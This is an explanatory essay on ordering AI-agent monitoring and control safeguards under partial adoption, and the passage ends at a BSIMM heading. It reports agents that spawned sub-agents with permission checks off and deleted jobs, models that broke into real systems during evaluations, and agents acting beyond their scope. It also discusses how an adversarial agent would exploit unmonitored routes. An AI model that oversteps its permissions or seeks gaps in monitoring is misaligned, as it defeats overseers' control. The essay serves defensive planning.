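# Ordering AI monitoring and control measures for partial adoption

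## What is being rolled out, and what counts as a step that reduces risk

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools. It can take many steps, such as reading files, running commands and calling other services, before a person looks at the result. Coding agents, which write and test software, are the most common kind. According to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki's summary of a study by the AI company Anthropic, software engineering makes up about half of all agent activity on the interface Anthropic sells to developers. Safeguards are the measures organisations use to prevent, detect or limit the harm an agent could do.

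*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor at Google that has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks. Most of the events it flagged showed no adversarial intent, and often the agent had misread its instructions or pushed too hard to finish the job. Google still plans its defences as if an agent might work against its owners, an approach researchers call AI control.

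Suppose a software company runs coding agents and has the money and staff to add one safeguard a quarter. It plans to add seven: an inventory of agents, logs, permission limits with sandboxes, delayed monitoring, human review, real-time blocking, and incident response. Installing them all would take almost two years, and a bad quarter or a new chief executive could end the programme after any step. There are 5,040 possible orders, and the company has to decide which safeguard to install first.

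### The seven measures

An inventory is a list of the agents in use, with an owner for each and a note of what it can reach. It needs nothing from the other six, and most of them need it, because nobody can log or restrict an agent they don't know about. The gap may be large in ordinary companies. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, reported the figure in that title from research by Reco, a security vendor. (Reco has an interest in the answer, and a count of tools tells us little about how much anyone uses them or how dangerous they are.)

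Logs record what each agent did. They don't stop any action by themselves, but delayed monitoring and later investigations depend on them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among leading AI developers, describes logs as a cost-effective support for other measures because developers can search them for patterns that real-time detection missed. Logs also contain private material, so keeping them creates a privacy risk even if nobody reads them.

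Permission limits restrict what an agent may do, and a sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent runs. Typical limits cut off the network, close parts of the file system, or require a person's approval before code runs. Unlike most of the seven measures, these can work while nobody is watching. If every other safeguard fails, the agent still can't reach what the sandbox blocks. However, someone does need to check that the restrictions are actually in place.

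In delayed monitoring, which AI companies call "offline" or "asynchronous", a monitor, usually another AI model, reads transcripts of agents' work after the fact and flags suspicious ones. This requires logs for the monitor to read and people to review what it flags. Human review in turn depends on the monitor, because people read too slowly to check every transcript. Reviewers also need the authority to suspend an agent, since otherwise they can only report the problem.

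Real-time blocking checks an action before it runs instead of after. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into categories, which monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a human. Blocking needs a more accurate monitor than delayed review does, because a false alarm stops an engineer's work instead of taking up a few minutes of someone's time in a review queue. Enough of these stoppages will get the system switched off.

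Incident response comprises the people and procedures for containing and repairing damage, which includes revoking keys, restoring data and telling whoever was affected. It depends on all the measures that come before it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including one that was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this fast response could not prevent access before anyone knew.

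### Three ways to be half-finished

A deployment is partial when any part of the planned safeguards is missing, covers only some of the activity it is meant for, or works less well than planned. Anthropic has disclosed a case of each.

The gap in coverage involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. According to ai.rud.is, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led that agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. Monitoring elsewhere in the company, however good, did not help here. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's admission that delayed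 monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

Anthropic's review of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, is an example of a safeguard that was weaker than planned. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments and human reviewers ruled on the flags, as planned. But Anthropic found that in some cases reviewers had dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was also producing environments faster than it could vet them. This is quality control of training rather than supervision of agents at work, but the same thing could easily happen to any team with a long queue of mostly harmless alerts.

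In the case of the missing link, the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biology questions did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the conversations through which outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. These conversations involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) traces the gap to a setting intended for internal testing, which turned off the blocking and, by accident, the recording of flags. If it had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would still have had flags to review. A later search of the stored conversations, with a newer model as the classifier, flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

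Monitor coverage, monitor quality, and the handling of flags should be considered separately because they call for different spending. Extending a monitor to more traffic doesn't fix the problem of reviewers who dismiss flags without checking them, and a better monitor doesn't help if nobody acts on its flags.

### What the terms measure

The US standards institute, NIST (2026), says that best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring AI systems after deployment are still at an early stage. Shah and Flynn's three measures (coverage, recall and time-to-response) are a good starting point, though their definitions need some tightening.

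*Coverage* is the share of activity a safeguard applies to, and it depends on how activity is measured. Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a week. Of these, 99,000 are edits and test runs inside a sandbox, and 1,000 affect live systems by releasing code, changing customer records or sending email. A monitor that reads only the sandbox work covers 99% of actions. If the other 1,000 actions account for 95% of the expected harm, the same monitor covers only 5% of that harm. This second figure is its *harm-weighted coverage*, which is the measure to use for safety decisions.

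The example is plausible. According to the summary at jc-aiwiki, 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If a company's agents are similar, all their irreversible actions could fall within the missing 1%.

Other denominators mislead in other ways. A monitor that reads 99% of logged traffic misses everything that isn't logged, and one that covers 99% of the agents in an inventory misses any agents that weren't listed. Coverage can also vary widely within one company. One monitor at Anthropic saw roughly half of the text from common agent software but 0.2% of another class of internal traffic. The same problem arose when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three in which its models had broken into real systems. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask what time period, which models and which types of evaluation those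 runs covered. Without those details, the figure of 141,006 can't support a claim that there were only three. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that companies report coverage separately for each type of deployment, which would address much of this problem.

*Recall* is the share of harmful actions within coverage that the monitor flags. Since real sabotage is rare, companies estimate recall with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain actions a misbehaving agent might take. GovAI points out that the figures companies report differ from the figure one wants. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees independently flagged. That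 would be reassuring if employees caught the subtle cases, but there is no particular reason to think they do.

*Timely response* is the probability that someone, or some mechanism, stops or undoes a flagged action before it does harm. Unlike the time-to-response that Shah and Flynn track, this probability accounts for how soon the harm would occur. A response after an hour is soon enough if the agent wrote a bad line of code that ships next week, but too late if it emailed a customer. Shah and Flynn make much the same point when they accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions and call for real-time prevention of the most dangerous ones.

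*Exposure* is the harm to expect if no monitoring were in place. It depends on how many agents an organisation runs, what they can reach and how freely they act, so it can change over time. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company's engineers wrote that a year earlier they would have refused outright to give Claude, Anthropic's model, enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and they credited it with making developers more productive. The remaining risk depends on both exposure and how much of it the safeguards remove through their combined coverage, recall and timely response. An organisation can therefore improve all three and still face more risk if its exposure grows enough to outweigh the improvements.

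*False confidence* is a belief that protection is greater than it is, strong enough to change what people do. A mistaken belief that changes no decision does no damage, so the definition excludes it. Those three break-ins are a plausible example of false confidence. Anthropic ran its models in an outside partner's test environment that should have had no internet connection but did. It ran them with their cybersecurity safeguards deliberately off and told the models they had no internet access. It later conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's isolation. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and did so afterwards. The company doesn't say that it built so few other defences because it trusted the isolation, but that is the natural reading. In its separate study of the models' behaviour, Anthropic concluded that proper isolation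 would have prevented the incidents.

People outside the organisation may also hold the mistaken belief. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that companies in banking and health care are deploying agents without the monitoring that regulators and safety experts assume is in place.

### The test for a step

A step reduces risk if expected harm is lower after it than before, once people and agents have adjusted to it. A *monotone rollout* is an order of adoption in which risk never rises from one step to the next, so it can include steps that don't change risk by themselves. For example, an inventory probably prevents no harm in the quarter when the company compiles it, and neither do logs that nobody reads yet. A company that might have to stop at any moment should be wary of taking several such steps in a row.

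Plans tend to leave out how people and agents adjust to a new measure. Engineers who hear that a monitor is running may approve an agent's proposals without reading them, and managers may grant access they would otherwise have refused. Anthropic warns its testing partners that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task, which makes them more likely to act outside the scope of the exercise. A badly designed permission limit that makes an everyday task impossible could plausibly have the same effect.

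One complication in applying the test is that exposure may be growing anyway. Anthropic's security team concluded in early April 2026 that exposure was growing faster than defences, and in that situation harm can rise in the same quarter that a good step is introduced. The fair comparison is with the same quarter *without* the step, so that only the extra exposure a safeguard encourages counts against it. Growth from other causes is a reason to introduce safeguards sooner.

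The other complication is that nobody observes expected harm directly, and the obvious substitute, a count of incidents, can mislead. When a company starts monitoring, it learns of more problems. For eleven months the contractor channel produced no biology flags, which from the outside looks the same as eleven months without misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since downgraded the safety verdict it gave itself in February, in the middle of that period.

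Whether each step reduces risk is a separate question from whether the finished programme is good. Take two plans with the same budget, and set the company's expected yearly loss today at 100 (the numbers are invented). Plan A tightens permissions first, which lowers the loss to 80, then adds a monitor with reviewers, which lowers it to 40. Plan B installs the monitor first, with nobody assigned to respond to its alerts, and the loss rises to 110 because engineers relax their own checks. The company later adds reviewers and limits based on what the monitor has found, and the loss falls to 30. B is better if both plans are completed. But if the money runs out after one step, A leaves the company at 80, while B leaves it at 110, worse off than if it had done nothing. On these numbers, and ignoring the extra harm under B between the two steps, A has the lower expected loss if the chance of stopping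 halfway exceeds one in four.

So monotone rollout isn't an absolute rule. A company that was certain to finish could reasonably accept a small, brief rise in risk in exchange for a better result. Few can be certain, because staff and priorities move even where money is plentiful. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers across too. Each team had criteria to meet before it returned to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. The company later wrote that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A temporary reassignment also affects which measures to build while the extra people are there. Human review and incident response shrink when those people leave, whereas a default block on outbound network traffic, which Anthropic also put on its computing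 clusters during those months, stays in place until somebody changes the configuration.

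## Theory: when a partial safeguard lowers risk and when it raises it

Coverage, recall and timely response work in succession, so a monitor's effect depends on their product. Call harm-weighted coverage h, recall r and timely response q. If exposure is E, the remaining risk R is

R = E × (1 − h × r × q)

If any of the three factors is zero, R equals E and the monitor stops nothing, however good the other two are.

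Suppose h = 0.8, r = 0.7 and q = 0.9. Their product is 0.504, so risk falls to 49.6% of E. The break-even exposure is 1/0.496, or about 2.02. If the company responds to its new monitor by letting agents do slightly more than twice as much dangerous work, risk returns to its original level. The company may still accept this because agents are useful, but the monitor will have increased productivity without improving safety.

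A monitor can read 99% of agent traffic but cover only 40% of expected harm. With the same recall and response, it removes 25.2% of the risk, and the break-even falls to 1.34. A manager who mistakenly puts the 99% into the formula will think the monitor removes 62.4% of the risk and that exposure could grow to 2.66 times its current level without raising risk. If the manager then doubles agent use, risk rises from 100 to about 150 instead of falling to about 75 as expected.

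Multiplying the factors is valid as long as each is a share of the harm counted by the previous one. That makes r the share of covered harm that the monitor flags, and q the share of flagged harm that somebody stops in time. Companies are more likely to take r from a test set and q from a record of response times, and to multiply them as if they were independent of each other and of the harm's severity. Suppose responders deal with 90% of flags in time, but the late 10% are the sent emails and deleted databases, which carry half of the flagged harm. Then q is 0.5 rather than 0.9, the remaining risk is 72% of E, and the break-even is 1.39. Companies can also overestimate the remaining risk, for instance if the monitor flags a larger share of destructive actions than of trivial ones.

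Coverage can also fall as exposure grows. The break-even of 2.02 applies when the monitor covers new agent work as well as it covers the old. If all the growth happens where the monitor doesn't reach, such as in a newly connected customer database, the monitor removes the same absolute amount of harm as before. Growth of 50.4%, rather than 102%, is then enough to cancel the gain.

### The same three measures in different orders

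Let a company start with a risk of 100 and plan a monitor, a team of responders and a set of permission limits. The monitor has h = 0.5 and r = 0.7, while q is 0.9 once the responders exist and 0 before that. The limits cut exposure by 40%. Once a monitor is running, managers widen agent use by 30%, whether or not anyone answers its alerts. (The numbers are invented.)

If the monitor comes first, it stops nothing, but agent use grows, so risk rises to 130. The responders bring risk down to 89.1, and the limits then lower it to 53.4. If the limits come first, risk falls to 60. It stays at 60 when the responders arrive, because they have no alerts. The monitor then cuts risk to 41.1, but wider use of agents raises it to 53.4.

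The table gives the risk after each step for all six possible orders and includes the wider use as soon as the monitor is running.

| Order | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, responders, limits | 130 | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Monitor, limits, responders | 130 | 78 | 53.4 |
| Limits, monitor, responders | 60 | 78 | 53.4 |
| Responders, monitor, limits | 100 | 89.1 | 53.4 |
| Responders, limits, monitor | 100 | 60 | 53.4 |
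| Limits, responders, monitor | 60 | 60 | 53.4 |

Every order ends at 53.4, but the average over three equal periods is 90.8 for the order in the top row and 57.8 for the one in the bottom row. Risk rises at some step in all three orders that put the monitor before the responders, and in none of the others. Adding limits first, then responders, then the monitor keeps risk at least as low as any other order does at every step.

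Managers behave the same way in all six orders. With responders in place, the break-even for this monitor is 1.46, so widening use by 30% cancels only part of the monitor's risk reduction. Without responders, the monitor provides no risk reduction to offset wider use. The good order has limited room for error, since its last step would raise risk from 60 to about 62 if managers widened use by 50%.

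The endpoints match because the formula depends only on which measures are in place, not on the order in which the company adopted them. In practice, access is easier to grant than to withdraw, and engineers who have had wide access for six months may resist the limits. If the limits then cut exposure by only 20%, the monitor-first order ends at 71.2. But the company might also learn from the monitor's records which permissions agents never use, and so choose better limits.

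The example also assumes that the limits remove harm evenly from monitored and unmonitored work. Suppose they remove it only from the half that the monitor covers. The monitor then covers only 10 of the remaining 60. It removes 6.3, but wider use raises the total to about 70, so the last step increases harm. If the limits act only on the half that the monitor doesn't cover, the same three measures end at about 37. A company that knows which work its monitor won't cover should therefore apply its first limits to that work.

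### When taking the best next measure works

The obvious way to order measures is to adopt whichever one lowers risk most now, then repeat. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule. It carries a guarantee when benefits are *submodular*, meaning that they have diminishing returns, so a measure adds no more to a large set of safeguards than to a smaller set within it. Two monitors that read the same transcripts usually fit this description, since the second mostly flags what the first has already caught. The guarantee also requires that adding a measure never raises risk.

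Under these conditions the greedy rule secures at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%, where e ≈ 2.718) of the value of the best possible set of the same size. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical proof. At each step there is a gap between the value of the measures the company has so far and the value of the best set of k measures. At least one measure in that best set must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, because otherwise, with diminishing returns, all k together couldn't close it. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap, which is never more than 1/e. The greedy rule therefore secures at least 70% of the best achievable value for three measures and 66% for seven.

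One greedy order carries this guarantee at every stopping point, so it suits a company with an uncertain budget. Bienkowski and colleagues study this kind of ordering for large infrastructure projects, which also need to be useful long before they are complete. They asked how much better an order could be if computing time didn't matter. At the worst stopping point, the best set can be worth 1.582 times what the greedy order has achieved. Their new method reduces this to 1.373. They also prove that for some problems no order gets below 1.25, so some loss is unavoidable there if a company must commit to one order before knowing its budget.

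The method picks a whole bundle of measures that adds a lot of value for its size, then works through the bundle with the most valuable measures first. This requires finding the best set of every size, which is impractical with thousands of options, but seven safeguards have only 128 combinations, few enough for a spreadsheet. The hard part for a company is estimating what each combination is worth.

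The greedy rule's guarantee fails when measures complement each other. Suppose the permission limits are in place, risk is at 60, and the company can add two more measures. The options are the monitor, the responders, and a training video and a reminder banner that each lower risk by half a point. Neither the monitor nor the responders lower risk alone, so the greedy rule selects the video and the banner, which lower it by one point in total. The monitor and responders together would have lowered it by 18.9 points, before accounting for any wider use of the AI. If the video and banner were less useful, the greedy rule would achieve an even smaller share of the best possible reduction, and that share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

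Researchers have extended the greedy analysis to roughly submodular cases using the *submodularity ratio*, which compares the gains from adding measures one at a time with the gain from adding them together. The guarantee weakens as the ratio falls, and for the monitor and its responders the ratio is zero, because the separate gains total 0 and the joint gain is 18.9. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (2017) gives a scaling method that covers a wider class of problems and stays within a factor of about 2.618 of the best set at every size. But the method requires that any set can be built up so that the average value per measure never rises, and with the monitor and its responders the average rises from zero to a positive value when the second is added.

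The practical fix is to treat the monitor and its responders as one measure, hire the responders first, and compare the pair with the other options. It also helps to score each measure by what it would do if installed now, because a planner who credits the monitor with its value in the finished programme will install it first and take the company to 130.

### Second best

A company that evaluates its bundles of safeguards correctly can still go wrong by copying the settings of a finished programme. The theory of second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, explains why. If an optimum requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting as many of the others as possible may make things worse. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's illustration of an economy with one competitive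 sector, one monopoly that nobody can change and one regulated monopoly. In an ideal economy, the regulator would set the price equal to the cost of producing one more unit. With the other monopoly in place, the best price is generally higher.

Agent access has the same structure. Suppose a company chooses a level of access a, with a benefit of 10a and an expected harm of a² × (1 − p), where p is the share of harm that monitoring removes. If monitoring removes half the harm, the best level of access is 10, for a net gain of 50. With no monitoring, the best level is 5, for a net gain of 25. But if the company adopts the complete programme's access level of 10 before it has the monitoring, benefit and harm are both 100, and it gains nothing instead of the 25 it could have had at level 5.

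Economists disagree about how far to take this. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey insists that the theorem only rules out using the conditions for an ideal economy as a guide to piecemeal reform. In his view, it doesn't follow that governments should do nothing until they have worked out the best attainable state of the whole economy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had argued that policymakers who know nothing about how one market's distortions affect another should stick to the ideal rules. Lipsey replies that with so little information they should leave things as they are, because a small change is as likely to be wrong as right and, under Ng's own assumptions, a change in the wrong direction does more harm than one in the right direction does good.

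Security teams can usually tell that blocking an agent's access to a payroll system it never uses lowers risk, whatever other safeguards are missing. They have much less reason to be confident about removing approval prompts now because they expect to add a monitor next year.

The mathematics isn't specific to economics, and Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the model from its economic interpretation to apply it elsewhere. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's summary of that work describes the ideal as a list of continuous variables. Access levels and staffing fit that description better than a blocking rule that is either on or off, so for safeguards the theorem is better read as a warning than as a method of calculation.

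### The weakest link

The formula at the start of this section treats coverage as an average. This is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that misreads its instructions doesn't seek out unmonitored systems. Covering another tenth of the expected harm therefore gives about a tenth of the benefit of covering all of it. The average is less suitable for an adversary, who can choose to act where there is no monitor.

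Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished several ways contributions to a public good can combine. The usual assumption was that they add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the total equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution.

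The same rules can describe safeguards. Suppose an agent could reach customer records by three routes, and the chances of stopping it are 90%, 60% and 20%. If the agent knows this, it takes the 20% route, so improving the 60% route to 90% achieves nothing. If all three routes start at 20%, improving one or two of them also achieves nothing, and the whole benefit comes with the third. Such a rollout is monotone, since risk never rises, but a company that stops before the last improvement has paid for most of the work without reducing its risk.

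Best-shot protection has the opposite pattern. If every route passes through one network gateway, a strong block there can make weaker checks behind it redundant. A company that can find such a point should start there, because the block delivers its benefit in one step.

Real agents probably fall somewhere between accidents and adversaries. An agent that pushes too hard to finish a job, as some flagged by Google's monitor did, may try different routes until one works, and so find the weak one without intending harm.

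### Waiting to see where attacks fall

If the weakest link matters most and the defender doesn't know which link it is, the defender can wait for an attack to reveal it. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010), a short version of a 2009 paper, models this choice. A defender faces 25 possible threats and can pay to block each one. The defender has only a rough estimate of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs. In each round, the defender decides what to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest method still open if it is profitable.

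Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack. At moderate uncertainty, the first buys 12 defences, suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds and earns a 31.2% return on its security spending. The second starts with 9, suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds and earns 52.8%. At high uncertainty, the defender who must buy everything at the start buys nothing and suffers an attack in every round. The one who can add defences later still buys 7 at the start, and attacks succeed in 15.7% of rounds. Being able to add defences in stages can therefore make defence worth paying for when it otherwise wouldn't be. Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's own costs, which is a large omission for an AI company whose agents could harm other people.

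A defender can also reduce uncertainty without waiting for an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include secure engineering before a system goes live, which tells the defender more about the system's weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs. Böhme and Moore's figures suggest how much this could help. Going from high to moderate uncertainty cuts the share of rounds with attacks from 15.7% to 6.1%, while the defender who can wait buys only two more defences at the start. An inventory of agents, or a few weeks of testing what they can reach, may therefore deserve an early place in the order even though neither blocks anything.

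*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a stronger case for reacting and is more explicit about when it fails. The defender has a fixed budget to spread over the routes through a system. It starts with no knowledge of the routes and, after each attack, shifts money towards those the attacker used. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return on its costs gets arbitrarily close to what it would earn against the best fixed defence, even one chosen with full knowledge of the system in advance. The defender has to learn from the full history of attacks, because one that spends its whole budget on the latest attack does badly.

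This result holds only if the defender can survive several attacks, move its budget without penalty and observe what the attacker did. A defender who waits also leaves every new route open to a first attack. These conditions are tolerable for a coding agent that breaks test suites, because the damage is visible, repairs are easy and an engineer can move from one problem to the next. They aren't tolerable for the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can take back a copy. The defender may also miss an attack entirely. In Anthropic's contractor channel, a defender waiting for flags would have seen none. A company that plans to wait should therefore first have working logs and block any attack it couldn't accept even once.

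### A simulated rollout: internet routing

The internet's routing system is one of the few systems in which researchers have simulated partial adoption in detail. Tens of thousands of separately run networks announce routes to each other using a protocol called BGP. A network can announce a false route and attract traffic meant for another. A safeguard called origin authentication checks that a network is entitled to announce the addresses it claims. Path validation also checks that the announced route exists, but it works only if every network on the route has adopted it. In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) studied how much protection path validation adds while many networks still lack it.

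The simulations used a map of the internet from September 2012 with 39,056 networks. In each attack, one network falsely claims a direct link to a victim, and all the others choose routes by their usual rules. The outcome is the average share of networks that still choose a legitimate route. With origin authentication alone, this share is already at least 60%, mostly because the false routes tend to be longer than the true ones.

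The benefit of adding path validation depends on whether networks act on it. A secure route may be longer or more expensive than an insecure one, so operators have to choose between them. In a survey of 100 operators, 10% would put security first, 20% would put it after cost, and 41% would put it after both cost and route length (the others didn't answer). Under the last policy, which was the most popular, the gain can't exceed 15 percentage points, whichever networks adopt path validation. When about half of all networks adopt it, the gain is about 24 points if everyone puts security first and far smaller under the other two policies.

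Earlier studies had recommended starting with the 13 largest networks, known as Tier 1. Lychev and colleagues simulated adoption by all 13 and their customers at the edge of the internet, about 20% of all networks. Unless operators put security first when choosing routes, the adopters' protection improved by less than 0.2 points. Most networks pay to reach a Tier 1 network, so during an attack they drop the secure route for a false one that looks cheaper. Starting instead with 13 large networks from the tier below and their edge customers improved protection by about 1 point with fewer adopters. The gain is still tiny, but it favors starting with the second tier rather than Tier 1.

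The number of secure routes on an ordinary day was a poor guide to the effects of partial adoption, because many of those routes disappear during an attack and many of the rest serve networks that would have been safe anyway. Lychev and colleagues tested one simple kind of attack and relied on what operators said they would do, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The broad pattern held when they added more than 550,000 links that the original map might have missed.

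Some networks ended up worse off, a result the paper reports under the heading "Security is not monotonic!" In one example, a Polish internet provider has a legitimate route of three hops (steps from one network to the next) and ignores a false one that appears to take five. Then its supplier adopts path validation and switches to a secure but longer route. The Polish provider has adopted nothing itself, and its legitimate route now takes six hops, so it sends its traffic to the attacker along the route that appears to take five.

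Such cases were rare, and bystanders gained from other networks' adoption more often than they lost. Lychev and colleagues also proved that this damage can't occur if every network ranks security below both cost and route length. This is the only one of the three policies with that guarantee, but it also has the smallest possible gain, with a ceiling of 15 points.

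## Expert consensus and surveys of practice: CMMI, SAMM and BSIMM

Few companies will estimate the value of every combination of safeguards before choosing the order in which to adopt them. Most will borrow an existing order. Software developers have had such orders for decades, in maturity models. A maturity model is a set of levels that describes how developed an organisation's practices are and suggests what to improve next.

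The three best-known maturity models order their practices on different grounds. For CMMI, experts judged which practices the others depend on. For SAMM, experts judged which practices are easier to start with. BSIMM's order is based on counts of what companies already do. None of the three was designed for AI agents. Newer models were, but they inherit much of the same logic.

### CMMI: finish one level before starting the next

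CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration) grew out of a US Department of Defense effort in the 1980s. The department wanted a way to judge software contractors before signing with them, because a lot of the software it bought arrived late and over budget. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Watts Humphrey, formerly of IBM, led the work on a questionnaire and a five-level scale. These became the Capability Maturity Model in 1991, and the institute merged it with related models to form CMMI in 2000. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, now owns CMMI and released version 3.0 in 2023.

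At level 1 (Initial), work gets done but depends on the individuals doing it. At level 2 (Managed), each project plans and tracks its work. At level 3 (Defined), projects adapt the organisation's standard process. At level 4 (Quantitatively Managed), managers control that process with statistics, and at level 5 (Optimizing) they use the statistics to keep improving it.

CMMI groups its practices into areas such as planning, configuration management, and incident resolution and prevention. A company can be rated in two ways. The staged route gives the whole company one maturity level, which it earns by meeting every required practice at that level and below. The continuous route gives each area its own capability level, so a company can advance in one area and leave another alone. For example, if level 2 requires ten areas and a company is at level 3 in nine of them and level 1 in the tenth,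 the continuous route reports each area's level separately, but the staged route rates the whole company at level 1 because of the tenth area.

Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) defended the staged order in version 1.1 of the original model, arguing that a practice without its foundations tends to fail under pressure, when a company needs it most. A team with a well-defined process (level 3) can still fail if its managers commit to an impossible schedule, which level 2 planning should prevent. Many companies had collected the detailed data that belongs to level 4 and then found they couldn't interpret it, because their projects all worked differently. A company would have the same trouble comparing flag rates across its AI agents if every team logged different things.

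A staged rating handles some complementary measures well. If a level required both a monitor and people to respond to its alerts, a company with only the monitor would get no credit for it, which is roughly right because a monitor does little good when nobody responds. But if the same level also required tight permission limits, the company would get no credit for those either, even though they work without a monitor or people to respond to it.

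The staged route also doesn't specify an order within a level. Version 1.3, from 2010, put seven process areas at level 2. A company following it was meant to finish all seven before moving on, but could take them in any of 5,040 orders, the same number as for the company with seven safeguards. A company that might run out of money during level 2 therefore had no guidance from the model on which areas to do first.

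Bollinger and McGowan (1991) were early critics of the evaluations that the government used to choose contractors. These evaluations graded companies largely on a short list of yes-or-no questions, so a few answers could decide a grade that looked far more exact than it was. Humphrey and Curtis replied that the questionnaire was only a starting point, and that trained evaluators followed it up with interviews and documents. This fairly answers the criticism that the grading was crude, but better interviews don't show that the levels are in the right order.

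In *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994), software tester James Bach criticized the model's ordering. Bach argued that the model was based on the experience of knowledgeable people rather than formal theory, and that it included little about how practices affect one another. Bach asked why training belonged at level 3 when a level 1 company needs it most, and warned that companies would pursue the level instead of the improvement it was meant to represent.

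The 1993 document had already answered part of this criticism by allowing companies to adopt any practice early, warning only that the practice would be less stable without its foundations. A level 1 company could therefore train its staff, but it got no credit for doing so, which gave companies that needed a rating to win contracts a reason to put off the training. Defenders also pointed to companies whose results had improved as they moved up the levels. Outcome studies are the way to test that claim. I think Bach had the stronger argument about the order of the levels, because each prerequisite is plausible on its own but nobody had tested the sequence as a whole.

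### SAMM: points for coverage

OWASP, a nonprofit community for software security, publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) for anyone to use. According to OWASP's *Quick start guide for version 2.0*, the model has 15 security practices in five business functions: governance, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each practice has two streams of activities, each with three levels. The guide describes lower-level activities as typically easier to do and less formal, so the order within a stream follows effort and formality rather than risk.

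OWASP's *Incident Management* describes the practice closest to agent monitoring. Its first stream, detection, is meant to shorten the time between a breach and its discovery, and its second, response, is meant to limit the damage afterwards.

At level 1, a company looks through whatever logs it has on a best-effort basis and decides who is responsible for responding. For AI agents, an engineer could read a sample of transcripts each week, and a named person could have the authority to suspend an agent. At level 2, the company follows a documented detection process that relies on automated evaluation of logs, and it trains staff in a formal response process. An AI monitor that reads every transcript would fit here. At level 3, the company actively manages and improves its detection process and employs a dedicated response team.

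Each level pairs detection with response, so a company that completes both before moving up never has elaborate monitoring with nobody to respond to what it detects. The scoring doesn't require this, however. An assessor asks one question for each activity, usually about how many applications it covers. "No" earns 0 points, "some" earns 0.25, "at least half" earns 0.5, and "most or all" earns 1. The points for the three levels add up to a stream score between 0 and 3, and the practice score is the average of the two streams.

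Partial coverage therefore earns partial credit in steps. For example, extending a monitor from 45% to 50% of agents doubles its points. The score also counts all applications equally, regardless of how much harm each could cause.

SAMM version 2 measures quality as well as coverage, according to OWASP's summary of the changes, and each activity has criteria that a company must meet before it can answer yes. For level 2 detection, these include an owner for the process and a path for escalating what it finds. A monitor whose alerts reach no one should fail these criteria if the assessor applies them strictly.

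Companies can use SAMM without aiming for level 3. OWASP's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* describes how each organisation sets its own target for each practice and adapts a template for organisations of its type. Earlier versions of SAMM had roadmap templates for software vendors, online services, financial firms and government bodies, each of which spread the improvements over several phases. These templates are the closest thing in SAMM to an order across practices, and they are also based on expert judgement.

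SAMM version 1.5 contained a principle close to a monotone rollout. OWASP advised companies to work toward long-term goals in small iterations that each deliver "tangible assurance gains". But companies usually show gains through higher scores, and a company's score can rise even when its risk increases.

### BSIMM: what other companies do

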